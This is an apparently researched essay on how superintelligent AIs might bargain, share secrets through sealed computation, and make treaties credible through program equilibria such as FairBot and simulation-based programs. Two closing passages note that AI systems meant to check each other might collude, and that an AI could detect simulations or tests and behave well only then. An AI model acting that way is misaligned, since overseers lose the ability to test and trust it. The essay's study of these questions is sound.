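In the example of the hidden reserve, a B that has the reserve expects 0.5 from war. If it could prove its strength and the two sides then divided the prize according to the true odds, it would get 0.6. But if opening its bases meant it would lose 0.2 to a strike on its weak point, it would be left with 0.4, so it refuses the inspection and risks war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, in their example, if A thinks B is unlikely enough to be strong, the only equilibrium is one in which a strong B ends up at war, even though B could have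 proved everything.

### Revealing a secret only on certain conditions

B would let the inspectors in if it could be sure that A would not use what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton modelled a way to arrange this. Each player has some private information, and whatever it reveals is true. Before the game, the players simultaneously submit one device each, which could be a computer program. Each device examines the others, then determines which players will receive its owner's information and what its owner will do in the game.

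In the war example, B's device could commit B to opening its bases if A's device will divide the prize according to the true odds and leave the weak point alone, and to revealing nothing and fighting otherwise. A's device makes the matching commitment. If B turns out to have the reserve, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6, compared with the 0.3 and 0.5 they would expect from war.

Their theorem generalises this. An outcome can be an equilibrium if the players can produce it and each player, knowing its own secret, expects to do at least as well as it could if the others punished it as harshly as possible without revealing their own secrets. This includes outcomes that waste nothing. In the proof, each player submits a device that reveals the player's information and carries out the agreed plan if every other device is the expected one. If one player submits a different device, the others keep their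 secrets from that player and punish it, so no player gains by deviating.

Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their secrets. In her setting, an outcome could be an equilibrium only if no player would gain by lying about its private information. This requirement makes perfect trading impossible in the Myerson-Satterthwaite case. Verified disclosure removes the requirement, so a buyer and a seller with these devices could trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

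The theorem has strong conditions. The players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is. They must be able to read one another's devices, and the devices must bind them. They also need a shared source of random numbers that they all trust. Even then, the theorem shows only that a good outcome can be an equilibrium. Many other outcomes, some wasteful, can also be equilibria, and the players still have to settle on the same one.

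An AI that lets the other side read its device may reveal secrets contained in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an AI could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules and show only the strategy. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies would read each other's code in full and report only what the devices had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Independently trained neural networks might still not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

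### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to war. In their example, each country sends a general to inspect the other's bases, including its secret weapons. The generals then negotiate over how the war would go, and afterwards forget what they saw. Humans cannot do this, but an AI could send a copy of itself into a sealed computation and have the copy erased at the end. The computation would run on hardware designed to stop even the hardware's owner from looking inside.

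*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of such an arrangement for an inventor and an investor. Without it, the investor won't pay for an idea it hasn't seen and doesn't need to pay for one it has, so the inventor reveals nothing. In the paper's scheme, each side sends an AI agent into the sealed computation, where the inventor's agent explains everything. If the agents agree on a price, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets the money. If they don't, the computation deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

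Suppose the idea is worth 0.5 with the investor's help, and the inventor could get 0.2 from it without that help. In the model, the agents share the extra 0.3 equally, so the inventor receives 0.35 and the investor keeps 0.15. Stephenson and colleagues proved that, if the seal is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully, full disclosure followed by a deal is the only equilibrium outcome. Moderate errors by the agents don't destroy the benefit, because the investor can cap its agent's budget and the inventor's agent can refuse a price that is too low.

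Cryptography makes it possible to prove a few selected facts about a secret and keep the rest hidden. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the side receiving the proof has to know which facts to ask about. A proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol does not reveal that it is an elephant and not a forklift. Second, a single fact can give too much away. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes. An AI that proved it had a decisive new weapon, without saying what it was, might likewise tell its opponent what to look for.

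This arrangement works only if nobody can get secrets out of the sealed hardware. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that did so by measuring the hardware's timing or watching how it used memory. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret between several hardware providers, so that some number of them would have to collude to steal it. If three had to collude, and each had an even chance of being caught, all three would escape only one time in eight. Each would then have a one-in-eight chance of gaining a third of the secret's value and a seven-in-eight chance of a penalty, so each would expect to lose by stealing the secret if it was worth less than 21 times the penalty. That might be enough to protect an invention, but a secret that could decide a war between superintelligences might be worth too much for any penalty a provider could pay to deter the theft.

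The agents also have to believe that the conversation is sealed. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten language models as agents for an inventor. A judge model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the conversation as unsealed and 0.45 when it described it as sealed. In two further versions, each model also received the result of a remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, to an average of 0.09. A successful check raised the average only to 0.47, because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

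The models were not really running in sealed hardware, and the experimenters made up the results of the checks. A low score might reflect something other than distrust. But Bottazzi and Park had seen a similar problem in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which language models that could negotiate under a promise of deletion formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not. They suspect that the models did not recognise when they were safe. A superintelligence might judge the evidence much better, but it would also have more reason to suspect hardware its rival could have tampered with.

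Finally, a sealed computation can check only what the parties put into it. An agent inside can test an invention on the spot, because an invention is information, but it can't inspect a fleet or a hidden factory. B could enter a false inventory of these as easily as it could send one directly. Someone has to compare the inventory with the physical world, as the generals do in Schlegel and Sun's example. The copies might finish their negotiation in a second, but inspecting weapons scattered across a planet or a solar system would take much longer.

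## Agreeing on how to divide the gains

Once A and B know enough about each other to see the settlement range, they still have to choose a point in it. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Two superintelligences could presumably find all the efficient agreements and so avoid waste. But of any two efficient agreements that differ in what they give A and B, one is better for A and the other is better for B, so more searching will not find one that both prefer.

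The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that people who predict that AIs will cooperate often overlook disagreements about how to divide the gains. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players lack only a way to ensure that both cooperate, which better technology might supply. When agents disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for, each one's obstacle is the other agent, which is also becoming more capable.

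### Two rules for choosing a split

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for picking one agreement from any set of possible ones. His rule picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is measured from its disagreement point. This agreement is called the Nash bargaining solution. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could possibly have made and makes that fraction as high as possible.

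Suppose A and B have ten tonnes of steel to share and get nothing if they disagree. Each tonne is worth 1 to B, the thumbtack maker, and 2 to A, the paperclip maker, but A's machines can use only five tonnes. If u_A and u_B are their payoffs, the efficient agreements are the points on the line

u_B = 10 − u_A/2, for u_A from 0 to 10.

The product of the gains is u_A × (10 − u_A/2), which rises until u_A reaches 10, so the Nash solution is (10, 5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 10 for both sides, so their payoffs are equal, and setting u = 10 − u/2 gives u = 6.67.

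| | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's steel (tonnes) | B's steel (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), the two rules share three requirements: the agreement must be efficient, treat sides in identical positions equally, and not depend on the scale each side uses to measure its utility. Because of the last requirement, the 2 in the example does not mean that A enjoys steel twice as much as B does. If A measured its payoffs in other units, both rules would divide the steel the same way.

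They differ on a fourth requirement. Nash requires that removing options nobody chose should not change the result. If A could use all ten tonnes, both rules would give each side five. Now suppose A can no longer use more than five. An equal split is still possible, so the Nash solution stays the same. But the most A could gain has halved, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that a side not lose when its opportunities improve. Suppose A's machines used to be worse, so that A got a payoff of 2 from each of its first 3.5 tonnes but needed all ten tonnes to reach 10. The Nash solution then gives B 6.5 tonnes. If A improves its machines so that five tonnes are enough to reach 10, B can keep more steel than before whenever A's payoff is above 7. Yet B's share under the Nash solution falls to five tonnes. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution,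 B gets 6.67 tonnes both before and after. Both requirements sound reasonable, but no rule can meet both along with the other three.

Attitudes to risk also affect how the gains are divided. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one agent values every slice of a pie equally, while the other is cautious and values its share at the square root of its size. The cautious agent gets a third of the pie under the Nash solution and 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both shares are less than half, so it has a reason to hide its caution. An AI could apply both rules instantly, but the results would be reliable only if the parties supplied honest utility functions.

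### When the two sides favour different rules

If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A demands 5 tonnes and B demands 6.67, so together they demand 1.67 tonnes more than they have. Both have calculated correctly, and each can defend its rule with a plausible principle. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that AI systems trained separately might arrive at a negotiation with such incompatible norms. It suggests training agents that can follow different norms in different circumstances. That would help if one side were flexible and the other were not. If both were flexible, they would still have to decide which of them should give way.

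Sufficiently intelligent agents may not all come to favour the same rule, even though they would presumably agree about arithmetic. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that how well a way of bargaining works depends on whom an agent bargains with. An AI that had mostly met agents who gave in would learn different habits from one that had mostly met stubborn ones. The essay still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept symmetric demands than lopsided ones.

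There are some reasons to expect the parties to choose the Nash solution. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, two equally patient parties end up close to it when they lose very little by delaying. The economist Eric van Damme also described a procedure in 1986 for parties who favour different rules. If their demands clash, they rule out any agreement that gives a party more than it has just demanded, then apply their rules to what remains. In the steel example, B demands 6.67, so the most it could get falls from 10 to 6.67, and its rule then gives it only 5.71. The next round gives it 5.33, and its demand keeps falling towards 5, its share under the Nash solution. But B can foresee this, so if it prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it has no reason to accept the procedure.

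People may not prefer the Nash solution either. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that they prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. AIs trained on human judgements might inherit that preference, but this is conjecture.

### Threats

Both rules start from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by changing what would happen without a deal. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 and each values its share in proportion to its size. If they would get d_A and d_B without an agreement, both rules give A a share of

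(1 + d_A − d_B)/2.

In the earlier example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so A gets 0.6. A would get another 0.05 of the prize if it could either raise its own payoff from war by 0.1 or lower B's by 0.1. A can therefore gain by threatening something that would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt B more.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. In his model, each side first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and has to carry this out if they do fail. Then they bargain. Suppose A and B would each get 0.3 if the talks failed and they left each other alone. A can threaten sabotage that would take 0.1 from itself and 0.2 from B. B can threaten sabotage that would take 0.1 from itself and 0.15 from A. A's share of the prize is then:

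| | B makes no threat | B threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| A threatens sabotage | 0.55 | 0.525 |

A and B each do better by making a threat, whatever the other does. So both make threats, agree on 0.525 for A, and never carry out any sabotage. But if the talks failed by accident, A would get 0.05 and B would get nothing, instead of the 0.3 each would have got without the threats. The danger is greater if both sides can also commit to demands, because those demands might be incompatible.

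They could agree to ignore threats and base the split on what each would get if left alone. In this example, that would give each of them half. But A gains from the threats, so it would lose by agreeing to ignore them. They might also disagree about what counts as a threat. If B depends on A's power station, A might say that switching off the supply is just what happens when they stop cooperating.

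### Dividing by the chance of victory

Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack makers avoid some of these arguments by dividing the universe according to their chances of winning a war. If both agree on the odds, this split always falls inside the settlement range.

But the rule rewards arming. Suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons, and a unit of weapons costs as much as a unit of the prize. If A buys G_A and B buys G_B, A ends up with

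G_A/(G_A + G_B) − G_A.

In equilibrium, each side spends 0.25 on weapons, so together they use up half the prize's value. They then divide the prize equally, as they could have done with no weapons. The rule spares them the damage of fighting, but they buy exactly as many weapons as they would if they intended to fight a war in which the winner took everything.

If they divided half the prize according to the odds and the other half equally, each would buy half as many weapons. They could not safely ignore the odds altogether, because if neither had weapons, either could secretly build a few and take the whole prize.

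Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two agents divide their labour between making guns and producing goods, and then split a piece of disputed land. Three rules for the split are compared:

- Splitting the surplus gives both sides the same gain over what they would expect from fighting.
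- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of their best possible gain.
- Equal sacrifice makes both give up the same amount from the best they could have hoped for.

If the agents are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so only the spending on guns differs. Spending is highest when they split the surplus and lowest under equal sacrifice, where the expected result of fighting has the least direct influence on the division. Both sides are therefore better off under equal sacrifice. The Nash solution was too hard to compare analytically, but in simulations it behaved most like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The ranking might not hold when the agents were very different, which matters for AIs that have developed separately.

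*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade to this kind of model. The Nash solution always leads to some arming, but if the possible gains from trade are large enough, at least one of the other rules can keep the peace without any. If the gains are small, both sides arm under every rule.

How a rule for dividing the gains affects arming depends on whether the AIs expected it before they met. Two AIs that have just met have already built whatever weapons they have, so dividing the gains by their odds of winning a fight would not change the resources they had used. But an AI that expected to meet others who followed this rule would have a reason to arm for years beforehand. Even a treaty agreed in a second could therefore follow a long arms race that used a lot of resources. *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) found that institutions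 and norms for settling disputes can limit arming, but AIs from separate civilisations would share neither before they met.

### Is bargaining or enforcement the bigger obstacle?

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by combining their utility functions in one agent. A commenter objected that bargaining over the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation, and that AIs would face it too. What would make this bargaining easier for AIs than for humans?

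Dai thought that enforcement was usually a bigger problem than bargaining. Better bargaining would not stop large companies from losing a great deal to shirking, monitoring, office politics and red tape. Everyone might be better off if they all agreed to stop, but nobody could enforce the agreement. Better bargaining also would not stop academics from chasing publications instead of working on the most important problems, because it is much easier to check whether someone has published a paper than whether the work was important.

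The commenter gave the examples of two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. He suggested that war happens only when the two sides do not both know who would win, and that AIs might be better at working this out. The reply was that knowing the odds is not enough to prevent war unless agreements can be enforced. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with a probability of 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten sides. But if A lost the roll, it could invade anyway, so B's chance of being conquered would rise from 0.9 to 0.99. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could then take the compensation back.

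Powell made the same point about drawing lots, but that point does not show that enforcement is the harder problem for AIs. Dai's examples come from human organisations, and AIs that could read each other's code might find promises much easier to enforce. The main remaining problem would then be choosing a division. Better enforcement could make that choice harder, because it is worth holding out longer for good terms if they will last forever. Fearon made this argument about states in 1998.

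Dai also tentatively suggested that AIs might bargain more easily because they could inspect their own utility functions and feed them into a formal rule. Another commenter doubted this, since an AI's goals may be hard to extract from its neural network. Dai replied that AIs whose goals were easier to separate out might outcompete the others. Even if he is right, the AIs would still have to agree on which rule to use.

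### Agreeing before anyone knows who is stronger

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that agreements to share power are like insurance, which has to be arranged before the outcome is known. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser will be left with 1 unit. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, and an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both.

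As the odds become more lopsided, the stronger side needs more to make a deal worthwhile, and less is left over to share:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Resources left after giving each side its minimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Early agreement could also prevent a dispute over rules. At even odds, the two sides are in identical positions, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 5,000 units each. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the weaker side gets about 1,150 units under the Nash solution and about 1,510 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so the two sides have a reason to disagree about which solution to use.

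The stronger side might still prefer to wait. Suppose its chance of winning is 80 per cent now and will be either 70 or 90 per cent next year, with equal chance. The amount left to share is about 8,400 units now and will average about 7,700 next year. If they always split this amount equally, the stronger side gains on average by waiting, because its fallback improves by more than its half of the amount shrinks, and the weaker side loses. But the weaker side can offer better terms now. If the stronger side takes 6,100 units today and the weaker side takes 3,900, both do better than they would expect to by waiting.

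This argument depends on both sides agreeing about the odds and disliking risk. Two AIs that valued every unit equally, as the paperclip maker does, would gain nothing from the insurance. They would still want to avoid the damage of a war, but a later agreement could do that too, unless they were spending heavily on weapons in the meantime.

Early agreements also face the problem of shifting power that Powell described. Forethought is unsure whether the parties could stop a side that pulled ahead from breaking its promise, but is more hopeful than not.

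The systems might also agree to terms they have not thought through. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. An AI that signed a permanent treaty moments after first contact might similarly give up something before learning what it was worth. Thinking quickly would help it consider what it already knew, but some relevant facts might take years of experiments to discover.

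Forethought suggests several safeguards, mostly with human parties in mind. A society could limit the share of their future resources that people can promise, perhaps to 10 per cent. The parties could let a future AI model cancel an agreement if it judged that they had made it unwisely. They could also set a time limit or a review date, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But a time limit gives both sides a reason to build up their strength before they renegotiate, and the easier it is to cancel a treaty, the less either side can rely on it.

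## Making promises credible by reading each other's code

Suppose A and B know each other's strength and have agreed on a 60-40 split. Each still needs a reason to believe the other will keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 2 from peace and 1 from open war, but a surprise attacker gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0, so both are tempted to attack. Human governments in this position can only guess at each other's intentions. AIs might do better, because a program's code determines what it will do, and another program can read that code.

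Game theorists study this possibility with a model called a program game. Each side submits a program that chooses its action for it. Each program can read its own code and the other's before it cooperates or defects. Neither side can replace its program after the other has read it. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither side could do better by submitting a different program.

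### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004, when he defined program equilibrium.

If both sides submit this program, both get 2. If B submits a different program, A's program detects the difference and defects, so B gets at most 1. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, B can switch to defection while A goes on cooperating. Here B can't change its behaviour without changing its code, which makes A's program defect.

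The same method can enforce many other agreements. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. So the programs could specify that B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives A an average of 2.4 and B an average of 1.2. B would accept this because it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. Reading code can therefore make a lopsided treaty as credible as a fair one, and the parties still have to choose between them.

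This program requires an exact match, which is its weakness. Both programs defect if B's version contains one extra space, or if it states the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all beforehand.

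Looser comparisons of text can be worse. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Two AIs already talking could avoid most of this trouble by agreeing on a program and both submitting it, much as governments sign identical copies of a treaty. The need for an exact match matters more if they wrote their programs before they met, as a probe from a distant civilisation would have to, or if the program is the whole AI, since two AIs with different histories will not have the same code.

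### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how the other program's code is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever.

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that analyzes the other program instead of running it. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system is reliable, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

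Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious. Each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither can go first, and that both will fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, himself included, all gave the wrong answer at first when they had no hints.

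The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems, which have fixed axioms and rules of proof, that are powerful enough to express statements about their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Then, by Löb's theorem, it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that a proof of P could be trusted only if it can already prove P. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove this for every P.

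The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then P is true." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. So if there is a proof of S, then P is true.
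3. This conclusion is S. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 for itself, so there is a proof of S.
4. By step 1, there is therefore a proof of P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This implication is provable in the system from the two programs' code. Löb's theorem then implies that there is a proof of P, so both FairBots find one and cooperate, without either having to go first.

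The default action matters a great deal. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect seems more likely to cooperate than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the argument also works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so two programs that look for proofs of defection will find them.

FairBot doesn't need its opponent to be an exact copy, so two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different proof systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gives it 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot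 cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

The second part of this test requires a stronger proof system than the first. To show that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot would find no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so PrudentBot has to assume that FairBot's system is consistent, which that system cannot prove about itself.

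### How long the proofs take

The original FairBot considers proofs of any length, so no real computer could finish an unsuccessful search. Critch limited the proofs to k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two FairBots cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If the limits are too small, they find no proof and defect. Critch's general result also covers other programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided they allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer.

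The result shows that short enough proofs exist, but they may be hard to find. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^148 possible texts of 100 characters, and no computer could try them all. A superintelligence would presumably write proofs as mathematicians do, by understanding the problem. It could also send the other side a finished proof along with its code. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding it, so two AIs with simple, well-prepared programs might finish this part in a fraction of a second.

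Even for simple programs, this is far from routine. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to work out how small programs would treat one another. They call running the programs' own proof searches computationally impractical, so they instead proved what each program would do. The project took about two months and 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. Much of this was groundwork that later projects could reuse.

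Duclaux and colleagues also found cases they could not settle. Suppose B's program cooperates only because its search for some proof fails. For A's FairBot to cooperate, it has to prove that B's search fails, and that proof may be longer than any B's search would have considered. If A and B have the same limit on proof length, A might fail to find the proof and defect, even though B would have cooperated. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic. AIs could avoid this by writing programs that cooperate when they find a proof, as FairBot does.

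### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a small change that makes simulating the other program workable. The proposed program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.1. A's program has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it simulates B's program, which also has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates A's. Eventually, one of the simulated programs cooperates without starting another simulation. The program simulating it copies this, as does every program further up the chain, so both sides always cooperate.

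A constant defector does badly against this program. It gets 3 on the 10 per cent of occasions when the program cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise, for an average of

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

It would get 2 by cooperating. In general, a constant defector gets 1 + 2ε, so cooperation is the best response as long as ε is at most 1/2.

A smaller ε makes defection less profitable but lengthens the calculation. On average, the chain contains 1/ε runs, which is ten when ε is 0.1 and a hundred when it is 0.01. A chain has no maximum length, but when ε is 0.1, fewer than 1% of chains have more than 44 runs. Fast AIs could finish ten runs quickly, but simulating an equally capable opponent takes a lot of computing power, as it does when AIs predict a war.

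Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat is no use to Fearon's gunslingers, but Oesterheld's program can detect a betrayal in a simulation and retaliate before anyone has fired a real shot.

### What simulating programs can enforce

Oesterheld's program works for two players, but not for three. If each player's program simulated both of the others, every run would start an average of 1.8 new ones when ε is 0.1, and the calculation might never end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but then if A sees B defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether B defected unprovoked or was punishing C.

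*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by having each program decide at the start how deep its simulations will go. The programs read this depth from a sequence of random numbers, and each simulation starts further along the sequence, so it has fewer levels left. The number of simulations can still multiply at each level, but most are duplicates. If the programs store their results, the average running time is finite and does not grow explosively as ε shrinks.

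If all the programs can read the same random sequence, they can sustain any average payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. Without a shared sequence, they can sustain fewer of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, but if two of the pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. With shared random numbers, full cooperation can be an equilibrium. Without them, a pirate who defects at random three-quarters of the time gets more than 10 on average, however the others respond, because the other two run separate simulations and one may see a defection and hire a lawyer while the other sees nothing wrong.

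This limitation matters less for a simple treaty between two AIs. Cooper and colleagues proved that it disappears in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of what the others do. The prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs qualifies because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A treaty among several AIs, in which punishment requires joint action, could need a source of random numbers they all trust.

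### Whether different designs cooperate with each other

AIs developed separately would probably not choose the same kind of program. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) analyzed theoretically whether five designs work together. One of them, CIMCIC, is a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's.

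| Program | Against its own design in different words | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy only | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation, ε = 0.1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 10% of the time |

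The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the other four, but those four all cooperate with one another, and each pair of them is a program equilibrium. FairBot can cooperate with the simulating program because that program copies whatever FairBot does. A proof that FairBot will cooperate is therefore also a proof that the simulating program will, and it follows from Löb's theorem that both cooperate.

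PrudentBot checks that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, but the simulating program would occasionally cooperate with one. If the check requires certainty, PrudentBot defects. With ε at 0.1, the check must be adjusted to accept a 90 per cent chance of defection.

These results are encouraging for first contact, but compatibility is easier in the prisoner's dilemma than it would be in a treaty, because all these programs aim for the same outcome, mutual cooperation. If A's program is written to accept no less than 60 per cent of the prize for A, and B's no less than 50 per cent for B, they will have no agreement to enforce, even if each can read the other perfectly. Researchers have designed other programs to soften such clashes.

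### When each side can see only part of the code

Real AIs might learn only a little about each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it faces, instead of its opponent's code. They used eight small programs, including FairBot (under the name DupocBot) and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program cooperates if the probability is high enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. The researchers were worried that AI systems meant to check each other might collude, but the same model applies to treaties.

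Full cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold of transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals reflected behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Programs that required 50 per cent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

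Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs can see. To find out which equilibrium would prevail, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful programs become more common. Above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. This is only weak evidence about two superintelligences meeting for the first time, since they would not have generations in which to discard unsuccessful programs. The exact thresholds also depend on the choice of eight programs, and some of the outcomes behind them rest on an assumption about the open problem in logic. More generally, AIs may not need to understand each other completely, but they need to understand more the more cautious they are, and AIs deciding whether to disarm would probably be very cautious.

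### The code may be a neural network

FairBot and similar programs need opponents they can prove things about. Today's AI systems are large neural networks, in which billions of numbers set by training determine what the system does. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. A could have a complete copy of B's network and still not know whether B would attack.

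One reply, suggested by Filan, is that the theory uses formal proof to model something weaker, the well-founded beliefs that agents have about each other, and that something like Löb's theorem may hold for those beliefs too. Oesterheld also reads the theory this way. Neither claimed to know that this is true, and the theorem's proof depends on exact rules that ordinary beliefs don't follow. For example, an agent that believes B will very probably cooperate may no longer believe it after a long chain of reasoning in which each step adds a little doubt.

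Simulation avoids the need for proof, since A can run a network that it doesn't understand. But the simulated B has to behave as the real B would. This is easy to arrange in the program game because B's program receives only code and random numbers. A real AI could look for signs that it is in a simulation and behave peacefully only when it finds them, so A would have to build a simulation convincing enough to fool a superintelligence. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing, which can deter bad behaviour only if the system can't distinguish tests from the real situation.

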